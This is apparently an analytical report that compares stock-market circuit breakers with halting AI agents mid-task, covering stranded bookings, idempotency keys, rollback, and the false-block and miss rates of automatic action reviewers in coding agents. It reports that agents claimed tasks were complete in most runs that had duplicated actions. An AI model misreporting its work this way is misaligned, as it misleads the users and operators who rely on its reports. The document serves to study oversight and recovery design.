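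The magnet effect is hard to confirm in real prices. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the UK government, notes that breakers may affect prices without being triggered, and that they are triggered too rarely for a reliable test. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points (4.54%) in the Dow Jones index stopped US share trading for half an hour. Prices fell rapidly after the reopening, and within 24 minutes the day's loss had reached 550 points, which closed the market for the day. A magnet effect could explain the second fall, but so could bad news that prices did not yet reflect.

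Because there were few halts to study, Chen and his co-authors examined how trading changes as a halt comes nearer. According to Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used transactions in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises, and trading volume went above normal. These results match the model, but they also match a simpler explanation, that traders are nervous for good reasons after a 6% fall. The study would need data on similar falls without a breaker to tell the two apart.

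Simulation is another way round the problem, because the researcher can remove the breaker and run the same market again. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines an agent-based model, in which many programmed traders interact, with records of nine circuit-breaker events in six countries in March 2020. In the real events, Dong and colleagues found that prices moved faster and traders behaved more alike as they neared the limit, which is consistent with a magnet effect. But trading volume fell in most of the nine events, whereas it rose in the futures study. A rush to sell before a halt should raise volume, so the falls in volume may be due more to buyers leaving than to sellers hurrying.

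If traders act before a visible threshold is reached, an exchange can try triggers other than price. In a model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt that depends on volatility weakens the magnet effect. Vereckey quotes Chen's advice that regulators should look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working, and should set wider limits where prices normally swing more. Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction before the US halts of March 2020 and thought the market would probably have been fine without them. Ackert and colleagues cite a 1995 paper in which Subrahmanyam argues that halts at an official's discretion can work better than automatic ones, because the official can use more information. In terms of the halting threshold, better information raises p in the cases that need a halt and lowers it in the others. Discretion also creates uncertainty for traders. On 24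 August, some market makers cut their bids because they did not know how long a halt might last.

### Halting one of several linked securities

Investors still have the same reasons to trade when one security is halted. Suppose investors want to sell $10 million of US shares and would normally sell half through fund A and half through fund B, which track the same index. Each $1 million of sales lowers a fund's price by 0.5%, so each fund would fall 2.5%. If the exchange halts A first, all $10 million goes through B, which falls 5% and reaches the edge of its price band. A's halt therefore causes B to halt, although nothing about B has changed.

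The arithmetic assumes that B's market stays as deep as it was, which is too optimistic. Dealers who can no longer hedge with A, or check their prices against it, will quote more cautiously in B, so each sale there will move the price further. Subrahmanyam also studied a breaker that covers both a main market and a smaller satellite. In his model, traders shift to the satellite before the halt, which makes prices there more volatile.

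Halting everything together avoids these effects but causes others. Liu and Zeng (2018), in *Circuit Breakers and Contagion*, model two companies with unrelated fortunes, one whose value changes smoothly and one whose value can crash. The whole market closes when the sum of the two share prices falls 7%, and a single crash in the second company is enough to trigger this. Holders of the first share then cannot adjust their positions until the end of the day, so its price must drop until they are willing to hold it that long. In their plotted example, the first share falls when the second crashes, though it would have risen without the breaker.

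When the index nears the threshold, bad news about either company raises the chance of a closure that would hurt holders of both. Investors anticipate this, so the two prices begin to move together. Liu and Zeng propose a separate circuit breaker for each share, which in their model removes the contagion and lets an exchange set a different limit for each company.

Halting securities separately is sound for unrelated companies. But a fund and its basket have the same value, and separate halts stop the arbitrage that keeps their prices together. It would make sense to pause near-copies at the same time and leave unrelated securities alone. The 2015 rules did not account for such links, so IVV could halt twice on 24 August while SPY, its near-copy, never halted.

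### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same market with and without halts, control what traders know and pay them based on how well they trade. Ackert and colleagues ran nine such markets, each with eight traders, nearly all master's students at Georgia Tech who had studied finance. They traded certificates that paid three random dividends, averaging $5 each, so a new certificate was worth about $15. Each trading period lasted three minutes. Before the second period, two of the eight traders received private information that narrowed the range of possible dividends, and the others learned it at the end of that period.

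In three markets, a large price move could end trading for the rest of the period. In three others it could stop trading for 30 seconds, and the remaining three had no halts. The initial price limits were 5% and 10% above and below $15. When a trade took place outside a limit, the experimenter drew a card to decide whether to halt trading, with a 50% chance of a halt beyond 5% and a 90% chance beyond 10%. The halts were random because real circuit breakers depend on the whole market rather than on any single price.

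| | Closure for the period | 30-second halt | No halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time open, out of 180 seconds | 88 | 160 | 180 |
| Trades per period | 2.78 | 4.93 | 5.54 |
| Trades per second while open | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Closing prices consistent with the private information | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

Students facing the threat of closure traded almost 40% faster while the market was open. Part of that could be an ordinary rush at the start of each period, which raises the average speed more when the market closes early. But the result held when Ackert and colleagues counted only trades before the first halt, and the students' explanations support it. One student in the closure group "tried to get that first trade in ASAP". None in the temporary-halt group reported hurrying, and several said the pause gave them time to think.

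Neither kind of halt made prices significantly more or less accurate. With or without halts, prices were furthest from the certificate's expected value in the second period, when only two traders had the private information. The difference in the last row of the table may mean that halts delayed the spread of that information, but it is not statistically significant. With three markets of each kind, only a very large difference would have been.

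Ackert and colleagues later ran a version of the experiment in which traders did not know whether anyone had private information. *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty About the Presence of Informed Agents* (2005) reports that students often took other people's trades as a sign of inside knowledge when there was none, and pushed the price away from its proper value. Halts did not correct this. A pause gives no new information to a trader who has misread the last few trades. The paper concludes that halts performed no useful function in those markets.

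Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, designed an experiment in which information does arrive during a halt. It tests another argument for halts, that they can stop a run, which is a wave of selling by people who fear that others will sell first. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare this kind of run with a run on a bank.

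In the experiment, four players each hold one asset. Each round has even odds of ending well, in which case each remaining asset pays 20 points, or badly, in which case everyone still holding has to sell. The first asset sold fetches 8 points, the second 6, the third 4 and the last 2. Players may sell at any time, but would earn most in total if they all waited. If everyone waits and the round ends badly, each gets 5 points on average, so waiting is worth 20 × (1 − π) + 5 × π, where π is a player's estimate of the probability of a bad ending. Selling first pays 8 points for certain, which is better once π exceeds 80%. A player who expects to be last in the queue would get 2 in a bad ending, so selling first is better for that player once π exceeds 67%. Magnani and Munro therefore expected the first sale when π was between 67% and 80%.

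Players did not know when a round would end. Every four seconds they all saw a good or bad signal. In some sessions the signals were right 67.5% of the time and in others only 53%. Some sessions also had a circuit breaker. If a second player tried to sell within three seconds of the first, the market froze for ten seconds, long enough for two more signals. If good and bad endings are equally likely at first, two bad signals raise the probability of a bad ending to 81% with the more accurate signals and to only 56% with the less accurate ones.

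The 80 students sold too soon. In sessions without a breaker, the first sale came when the probability of a bad ending was about 58% with good signals and 52% with poor ones. The breaker barely changed these figures, but it did change the players' total earnings, which Magnani and Munro measured as a share of the maximum possible. The breaker raised that share by 6.7 percentage points with good signals and lowered it by 5.6 points with poor ones. With poor signals, the first sale also came about three seconds earlier than without a breaker, a small magnet effect.

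The benefit with good signals is the more reliable of the two findings. It was just as large in the second half of the session, when the students had learned the game, while the harm with poor signals shrank to about 2.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The earlier selling also faded. The statistics seem to treat the rounds as independent although the same students played 55 of them, which would make all these results look more certain than they are.

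The experiment favours halts in one respect, because nobody in it has a good reason to sell early. A real halt also stops people who need cash or want to cut a risk they can no longer bear. For an operator, the useful finding is that the same ten-second halt helped or failed depending on what people could learn while it lasted. This is consistent with Greenwald and Stein's argument and with the invented platform example, where the inexpensive second test is worthwhile only if it can tell harmless sessions from harmful ones.

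Magnani and Munro also describe a round in which bad news arrived during a halt. Three bad signals led one player to sell, and a second player's attempt to sell triggered the halt. More bad signals followed, and by the end of the halt the probability of a bad ending was over 95%. Two of the three remaining players sold almost as soon as the market reopened. Without the halt, their sales would probably have been more spread out. This did no harm in the game, because the players would have had to sell anyway. On an exchange, a burst of orders at the reopening can push the price to the edge of the new band and trigger another halt.

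## Experiments on AI agents interrupted in mid-task

Players in Magnani and Munro's experiment held the same assets after a halt as before it, but halting an AI agent in mid-task can leave things in a state that nobody chose. Suppose an agent is booking a trip with one call to each of three companies, for a $600 flight, a $400 hotel and a $200 hire car, and the platform halts it after the second call. The airline and the hotel have confirmed their bookings and taken $1,000, but the car company has received no request. The trip is now a stranded transaction, an operation of several steps that a halt has left partly done.

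The halt stops the agent but doesn't cancel the flight and hotel bookings, which are in the companies' own records. Somebody has to resume the task, undo it or abandon it. Suppose the halt begins at 2 p.m., the airline charges $150 for a cancellation, the hotel cancels free until 6 p.m. and keeps $130 after that, and the car costs $40 more by the evening.

| Way on | Next step | Extra cost at 3 p.m. | Extra cost at 7 p.m. |
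|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | Book the car | $0 | $40 |
| Undo | Cancel the hotel, then the flight | $150 | $280 |
| Abandon | None | Up to $1,000 | Up to $1,000 |

The figure for abandoning is the worst case, in which the trip is useless without a car and nobody cancels in time. Resuming is clearly best if the halt was false, and undoing is clearly best if somebody tricked the agent into booking. An operator who does not yet know which happened will want to wait, but the cost of undoing nearly doubles over the afternoon.

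A halt during the second call is harder to deal with. The agent has sent its request to the hotel and received no reply. The hotel may have booked the room, may never have received the request, or may still be processing it and book the room a minute later. The agent's record looks the same in all three cases.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) gives an exact condition for this problem. Let h and h′ be two possible histories, Γ(h) what the agent can observe through its tools after h, and A(h) the set of safe next steps after h. The agent is stuck when Γ(h) = Γ(h′) but A(h) and A(h′) have no step in common. For example, if the hotel has booked the room, the safe step is to go on to the car, and if it has not, the safe step is to book the room. A better model does not help, because it receives the same input in both cases. The tool has to change so that it either gives the agent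 evidence that distinguishes the two histories or makes one step safe in both.

### Checkpoints and durable execution

A checkpoint is a saved record of a task's progress. In durable execution, the software that runs the agent keeps this record in permanent storage, so it isn't lost if the agent's process ends. The software records each call before making it, then records the result. After a restart, it reads the record from the beginning, reuses the saved results and continues from the first step that has no result.

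If the halt came after the hotel replied, the record shows two finished bookings and the agent goes on to book the car. If it came during the call, the record shows that the agent meant to book the hotel but not whether the booking went through.

Long tasks depend on agents being able to resume after an interruption. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents AI research projects that run for 12 to 24 hours, during which rate limits, crashes and spending caps routinely interrupt them. Its own agent saves the whole transcript after every turn, but the software must still repair any tool call that an interruption left without a result. OpenAI's Codex CLI, a command-line coding agent, sometimes started a new session after its internal retries failed and reported no error, so the earlier work was missing.

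Wang distinguishes resumable calls, which an agent can pick up again after a broken connection, from durable state, which survives the loss of the process. A platform that only freezes an agent can manage with resumable calls, but one that kills the process and starts another also needs durable state.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, added an extension for such durable tasks. An agent can now check later how a long job ended, or ask the tool to cancel it. According to *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), cancellation under the protocol is cooperative and does not undo work already done. An operator who presses "stop" may therefore halt the agent while the hotel's system completes the booking.

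### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but charging a card $400 is not. An idempotency key can make the charge idempotent too. The agent attaches a unique label to its request, such as "trip-17-hotel", and the hotel stores the label with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same label, the hotel returns the stored booking and charges nothing. The agent can then safely resend the request in all three cases above.

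Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking for an existing booking before resending a request is no substitute for a key. Suppose an agent without a key always gets the room booked within ten minutes when its first request is lost. It must then send a second request within those ten minutes. If the first request is instead only slow and takes effect after twenty minutes, the agent sees the same things up to the moment of resending, including an empty list of bookings, so it resends and the hotel books two rooms. Waiting longer helps only if the service guarantees a maximum processing time, and few services state one.

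The software should also save the label before the first attempt, so that the agent can reuse it after a halt. If the restarted agent makes up a new label, the hotel treats the request as new.

### Two-phase commit and sagas

Keys protect single steps, while two older techniques from database research deal with the whole trip. In a two-phase commit, a coordinator first asks the airline, the hotel and the car company to prepare. Each checks availability, sets the item aside, records a promise to sell it and answers yes or no. If all three answer yes, the coordinator records the decision to go ahead and tells each company to complete the sale. If any answers no, the coordinator tells them all to release what they set aside.

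If the coordinator is halted before the decision, nothing is bought. But if the three companies have already made their promises, they must wait, unable to sell the seat, the room or the car to anyone else. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) rejects two-phase commit for agents partly because of this risk of blocking. Independent companies are also unlikely to give a stranger's agent that much power over their stock. Some offer a temporary hold that expires by itself. This frees the stock, but the hold may expire just before the agent confirms.

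A saga, which the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987, commits each step as soon as it finishes and pairs it with a compensating step. For the three bookings T₁, T₂ and T₃, the compensating steps are the cancellations C₁, C₂ and C₃. If T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ to cancel the hotel and then C₁ to cancel the flight. Nobody has to keep stock locked while the other bookings are made, but for a while the customer has only part of the trip booked.

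This design has a weakness when an agent is halted, because it assumes that something is still running to carry out the cancellations. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensating step is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can itself fail. If a platform withdraws an agent's credentials when it halts the agent, the agent can no longer cancel the hotel. The platform needs a separate program that has permission only to cancel. This is also safer if someone has hijacked the agent, because the agent could not then be trusted to do the cleanup.

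### Actions that nobody can undo

Some steps cannot be fully undone. An agent can correct a sent email only by sending another. A card payment can sometimes be cancelled before it settles, but after that the money comes back only as a refund, which is a new payment and may not include the fees. A bank transfer may not be recoverable unless the recipient agrees to return it. Li's benchmark counts a double charge as a failure even if the agent refunds it later.

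The usual answer is to leave such steps until last. *Atomix* (2026), a system that adds transactions to agents' tool use, carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. Until the task succeeds, it holds back both actions that can wait, such as writes to local files, and actions it could not take back, such as emails, transfers and physical actions. In the paper's travel example, the reservations go ahead but the confirmation email waits, so a halt after the hotel booking would not leave a colleague with an itinerary for a trip that may never happen. *Cordon* (2026) similarly separates changes inside the agent's workspace, which it can roll back, from anything that outsiders can see.

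*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined, or 6%. It also lists a failure in which a restarted agent repeats irreversible actions from its log.

### Recovery from lost replies and crashes

In the experiments described here, researchers interrupted agents with crashes, lost replies, missing tools or new instructions, which leave unfinished work similar to what a false halt leaves. The results show how well agents and their software recover from an interruption, but none of the experiments halted a harmless agent to measure the harm a false halt does.

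*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) comes closest to testing a halt in mid-action. Xu collected 96 responses from two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), then replayed the actions the models proposed, small office tasks such as updating a support ticket, while deliberately breaking the software that carried them out. Xu's full system recorded each action in a ledger before sending it, gave it a fixed ID so that the ticket system could reject repeats, and checked the ticket system after a crash to find out what had happened.

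In 200 trials with a crash or a replayed request, the full system never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions repeated one in 117 trials. When Xu removed only the step of asking what had happened, the system still repeated nothing, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an action had taken effect, it had no way to determine whether the action had gone through. In the trip example, idempotency keys would prevent a second hotel booking without showing whether the first had succeeded. Removing the ledger and its related functions left all 170 actions in another test missing from the software's own records, and successful recoveries fell from 300 out of 300 to 200.

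Recovery was quick, with a median of 0.3 seconds on one machine and 1.1 seconds on the other. The permanent loss of capacity was a larger drawback. The full system completed about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version, although a typical action took only about a tenth of a second longer. That delay would hardly matter for an agent making three bookings, but the operator of a busy platform would need more machines.

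The safeguard also caused stoppages. The full system does not mark an action as finished until it has saved proof of it. When Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved, although the software had already sent them. This kind of halt protects the records but holds up the work. Xu found no harmless actions wrongly blocked in 1,000 trials, but those trials reused only six cases. One of the ten faults Xu tested was a pause or a hard stop, but the headline results do not separate it from the crashes.

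Xu replayed stored responses and so tested the software around the agent. Li tested the models' decisions in 25,930 runs with nine models, most of them from 2026. The runs used simulated services for billing, email, support tickets, social media, databases and software releases. A typical task was to bill three customers and notify the finance team. At a chosen step, the service timed out or returned an error, and Li compared what the agent did with a hidden record of what had taken effect.

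The six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of cases when its reply was lost, because they checked whether it had gone through before trying again. When the first request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of cases. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%, and Claude Opus 5.5's was 68%. A platform that cuts off an agent during a call can easily leave a request in progress, so the higher rates matter more for halts.

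Li also measured how long different ways of recovering took. In the table, success means every required action took place exactly once, and the times are simulated minutes per task, averaged over four models. The first request took effect after either a fixed 90 seconds or an unpredictable delay of between 40 seconds and two hours.

| Method | Success, fixed delay | Minutes | Success, unpredictable delay | Minutes |
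|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |
| Services accept idempotency keys | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

Waiting works well if the operator knows how long a slow request can take. Otherwise, using keys gives better results in about a minute than waiting does in fifty minutes. Across a wider set of faults, offering keys on every service cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of cases without being told to, and most of the remaining failures came from first attempts sent without a key. A few came from agents that changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1".

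Two of Li's other results are relevant to who should check the work after a halt. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a user who asks the agent whether everything is in order after such a run will usually get the wrong answer. Agents also duplicated actions less often on services with no way to look up past actions (13%) than on services with one (28% to 31%). Without a way to check, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of cases. The simulated operator always answered correctly within 15 minutes, which is optimistic, but the comparison suggests that giving agents a misleading way to check is worse than giving them none.

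Wang's experiment tested models from three families on the same tasks, with and without particular tool features. Resumable calls and durable state each raised recovery by 100 percentage points after the fault they were designed for. Every agent recovered with the feature, and none did without it. This gap is less surprising given that an agent cannot resume a job if the tool gives it no way to find the job again. The results do show that all three model families used the features correctly when they had them.

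### Lost tools and changed instructions

A platform may withdraw a single tool and leave the agent running. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested this with two open models, one six times the size of the other, and three kinds of agent software. When tools failed, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one, but the share did vary with the agent software. Most of the failures were permanent, so losing a tool for only a few minutes would probably lower the score less.

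Interruptions by users are milder, but agents do not handle them well either. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) compared six models on web tasks with and without interruptions that added to, revised or withdrew part of the request. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) interrupted five voice agents while they were reporting results. The agents had been told to resume the report after either a simple pause or a question from the user, but they did so in 74% of cases after a pause and only 49% after a question. If this carries over to other work, a halt that includes a question to the user may be harder to recover from than a plain pause. Gemini resumed after 90% of pauses but left out information in 43% of cases.

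In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 on four problems from a planning benchmark. The tests show what can go wrong when an agent replans partway through a task. In one problem, friends are travelling to a wedding when, at 1 p.m., a traffic accident triples journey times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had one of them, Pat, set out for the airport at 1:05, although he had already reached it at 12:40. Claude 3.7 mentioned the accident but left Pat's driving time unchanged. SagaLLM keeps a log of completed actions outside the model, which is meant to prevent errors like these.

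The evidence for SagaLLM is thin. Chang and Geng describe individual cases and give no recovery rate. In the accident case, o1's schedule also got everyone to the wedding on time, although they claim that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly. The travel bookings with paired cancellations illustrate the design but were not tested.

The most encouraging result comes from *ADEMA* (2026), a system for long research and writing tasks that saves its state as it goes. A run that its developers interrupted and resumed scored 8.45 for quality, compared with 8.64 for a normal run, and delivered 89.0% of the required output instead of 89.6%. A halt may therefore do very little harm if an agent has good checkpoints. But this is a single comparison, and the interrupted run used far fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so the two runs may not have done the same work.

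Agents also correct many of their own errors if nobody stops them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that these corrections took a median of two steps. This supports a short delay before halting reversible actions, much like the 15-second limit state in share trading. A delay is a poor rule for a step that sends money, and an operator watching an error cannot know whether the agent will correct it.

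### Undo and retry in STRATUS

The clearest measurement of the value of rollback comes from cloud computing. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. Before each repair, the system records the state of the service. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the fault's severity from alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. If severity has risen or the service has crashed, a separate program reverses the commands in order and the agents try another plan.

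One of their examples shows why the timing of a halt matters. To install an update, the agent shuts down every copy of a program, changes the program and starts three new copies. Severity rises from 15 to 22 during the work and falls to 11 by the end. A halt halfway leaves the service at 22, which is worse than either finishing the repair or never starting it. The operator can use the saved state to return to 15.

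Chen, Pan and their co-authors ran the system on 13 repair problems with GPT-4o, first intact and then with parts removed. The last column below is the total spending divided by the number of problems solved.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 | $1.27 |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 | $4.03 |
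| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 | $1.06 |

Retrying from the state left by a failed attempt solved only one more problem than not retrying, and it took the longest. The same probably applies to an agent that resumes after a halt without first checking what it left behind. The experiment used only thirteen problems and GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models may need fewer attempts, which would reduce the benefit of undoing failed ones.

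STRATUS achieves this partly by blocking any action that it cannot reverse. For example, it moves files to a backup area instead of deleting them. This is possible inside a cloud service, where one operator controls nearly everything, but an AI agent that books travel cannot reverse an airline's cancellation fee.

### How a halt spreads to other agents

Most of these experiments involved one agent at a time, or a group under a single controller. They do not measure how a halt spreads among agents that wait for one another, but a simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose a planning agent waits for a booking agent, which waits for a payment agent, and the platform wrongly halts the payment agent for five minutes. The booking agent makes three attempts of one minute each, then reports failure. The planning agent gives the job to a second booking agent, which pays for a room through a different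 payment service. When the halt ends, the payment agent finishes its original job and pays for a second room.

Each agent followed a sensible rule. The duplicate payment came from a timeout, which looks the same whether the other agent has failed, is slow or will be back in two minutes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of agents under stress, classifies a temporary timeout as a fault that a retry can fix and an account suspension as one that it can't. A halt may be either kind of fault, so the platform should tell waiting agents that it has halted their partner and when it expects to decide whether to lift the halt. A single idempotency key for the whole booking, which every agent passes on, would prevent the second payment only if both payment services or the hotel checked it.

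Some designs automatically replace a halted partner agent. The system in *MA-Mesh* (2026) sets in advance what should trigger a replacement and what the replacement should do. Automatic replacement suits crashes better than halts, because a crashed agent usually stays down, while a halted one may resume and repeat work its replacement has already done.

Undoing work is also harder when several agents are involved. If one agent books a hotel and another sends its address to a client, cancelling the room leaves the client with the wrong address. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. In STRATUS, an agent must hold a lock to change the cloud service, and only one agent can hold it at a time. If an operator halted the agent holding it without releasing the lock,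 neither another repair agent nor the undo program could start.

Retries multiply when each program in a chain makes its own. If the planner, the booking agent and the payment software each try three times before giving up, one payment can produce 27 requests (3 × 3 × 3). In Li's tests, automatic retries in the software beneath the agent, where the model does not see them, cut the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%.

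When a halt affects many agents at once, their retries arrive together. Suppose a payment service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 60. A ten-minute halt leaves 36,000 requests waiting. Afterward, the service has room for only 40 extra requests a second, so clearing the backlog takes another 15 minutes, and payments are disrupted for 25 minutes in total even if nothing else goes wrong.

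Retries make this worse. If each caller gives up after 30 seconds and sends its request again, the service can answer about 3,000 of the 36,000 in time. The other 33,000 callers resend, and unless the service discards their old requests, it uses most of its capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for. Letting agents back in batches, making each one wait a random time that grows after every failure, and discarding expired requests can stop the backlog from growing, but none of these can clear it in less than 15 minutes.

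A burst of near-identical payment requests from thousands of agents can also look like an attack. If the platform's alarm responds to volume, resuming after one false halt may trigger another, as happened on 24 August 2015 to funds that reopened with large unfilled orders. Exchanges could match the waiting orders in an auction, but an agent platform has to decide which requests to let through first.

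## Reports of halts on deployed agent platforms

Researchers who interrupt an agent in a test know what they interrupted and why. Outsiders know much less about stoppages on live platforms, for which they rely on providers' announcements, release notes, news reports and user complaints. This evidence is enough to classify the main stoppages of 2026, although some classifications are more certain than others.

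| Stoppage | Duration | What stopped | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sends flagged coding requests to an older model, from February | Varies by user | Requests or accounts | False in some cases |
| Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lose its newer models, 10 March | Unknown | Some free and paid accounts | Undecidable |
| Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a government order, 12 June | About 18 days | Both models, for all customers | Excessive in scope, trigger probably false |
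| A Codex update blocks ordinary code uploads, 9 July | Four days | Single actions | False |
| OpenAI pauses training after a breach, summer | Two weeks | Models meant for release | Justified |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use, September | Up to 11 days | Its most capable models | Justified |

### Automatic approval of single actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the user's own computer. In its original default mode, it asks for permission and waits for an answer before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Many users click without reading, so an approval does not prove that the interruption was unnecessary. But if users approve almost every request, the safeguard must stop a great deal of harmless work.

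In auto mode, an AI classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow or block an action. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no check. For riskier actions, a fast first stage gives a yes or no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage therefore cleared 95% of the false alarms, the same share as in the second test on the invented platform. Unlike in that test, it also cleared some true alarms. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the second stage let through about a ninth of the dangerous actions that the first had caught, raising the miss rate from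 6.6% to 17%.

At a rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless calls like those in the sample has a 55% chance of at least one false block. After a block, the software returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the job. The session stops only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The software then prompts the user for a decision, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended.

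Three false blocks in a row are more likely than a rate of 0.4% suggests, because an agent that has just been refused often tries something similar. The limit of 20 doesn't account for session length, so at 0.4%, false blocks alone would reach it after about 5,000 harmless calls. OpenAI's Codex has a limit that suits long tasks better. It stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, so a few false blocks spread over a long task don't add up to a halt.

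Codex also has an automatic reviewer. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely. The other 720 needed approval, and under the old rules each would have interrupted a user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask. Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to three, a 240-fold reduction, in line with the overall figure of about 200 that they report.

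In a comparison with users' own approvals, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests. The other 0.9% is a false-positive rate only if everything users approve is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that shows this is a poor assumption. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The reviewer was therefore probably right in some of its disagreements with users.

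Anthropic's experiment could not measure false halts, because every substituted command was dangerous. The testers also were not risking their own projects, which may have made them careless. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers from 14 August 2026, after strengthening the classifier against attacks. It published new miss rates with the announcement but no new false-positive rate, although a stricter classifier may well block more harmless actions.

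A stress test of auto mode produced much worse figures than Anthropic's. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the results for 253 actions in tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 harmless actions, or 19.8%, and let through 115 of the 142 that exceeded the user's permission. Among the riskier actions, which the classifier checks, the false-positive rate was 31.9%.

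The two sets of figures are compatible because most of the 10,000 calls at Anthropic were presumably routine, whereas the stress test focused on cases in which even a person might be unsure what the user had allowed. A user who gives vague instructions should probably expect a rate closer to the stress test's. In that test, 27 of the 49 blocks (55%) were correct, but more than half of all the actions were harmful. In ordinary use, harmful actions are rare, so the share of blocks that are correct must be much lower, as with any alarm for rare events.

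At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic regards this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls would have a 10% chance of a false block, so all the refusals could be false. They could also nearly all be correct, and somebody would have to examine a sample to find out.

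### Cyber safeguards on coding models

Other safeguards screen users' requests. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers look for signs of hacking and send suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion" of traffic but gave no number. It acknowledged that the classifiers might flag legitimate security work or work unrelated to security.

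Rerouting is milder than a halt because the agent keeps working, but it is harder to notice. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line program told users about it. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer reported that Codex slowed down on the afternoon of 12 February. The customer turned on detailed logging and found the older model's name in the responses. Access to the newer model later returned, but the customer had also completed OpenAI's identity check, so it is unclear from the post whether that check or a correction by OpenAI restored access.

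The identity check is OpenAI's main remedy for false flags. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* warned developers and security professionals that the safeguards might affect their work while the company adjusted them, and invited them to verify their identity. Users whom the classifier wrongly flags therefore have to do the work of clearing the flag. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user accused the company of locking people out with "false triggers about cybersecurity".

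OpenAI said it would move from checking accounts to checking individual requests in most cases. If a developer sends 300 requests in a day and a classifier wrongly flags the tenth, a check on requests reroutes only that one, but a check on the account can also reroute the remaining 290.

For some later models, OpenAI delays the request and tells the user why. With GPT-5.6, it may display a message that a request needs additional safety checks and offer a faster but less capable model in the meantime. A user who sees this message can decide whether to wait, but an agent working overnight can't make that choice unless someone has told it in advance which option to prefer.

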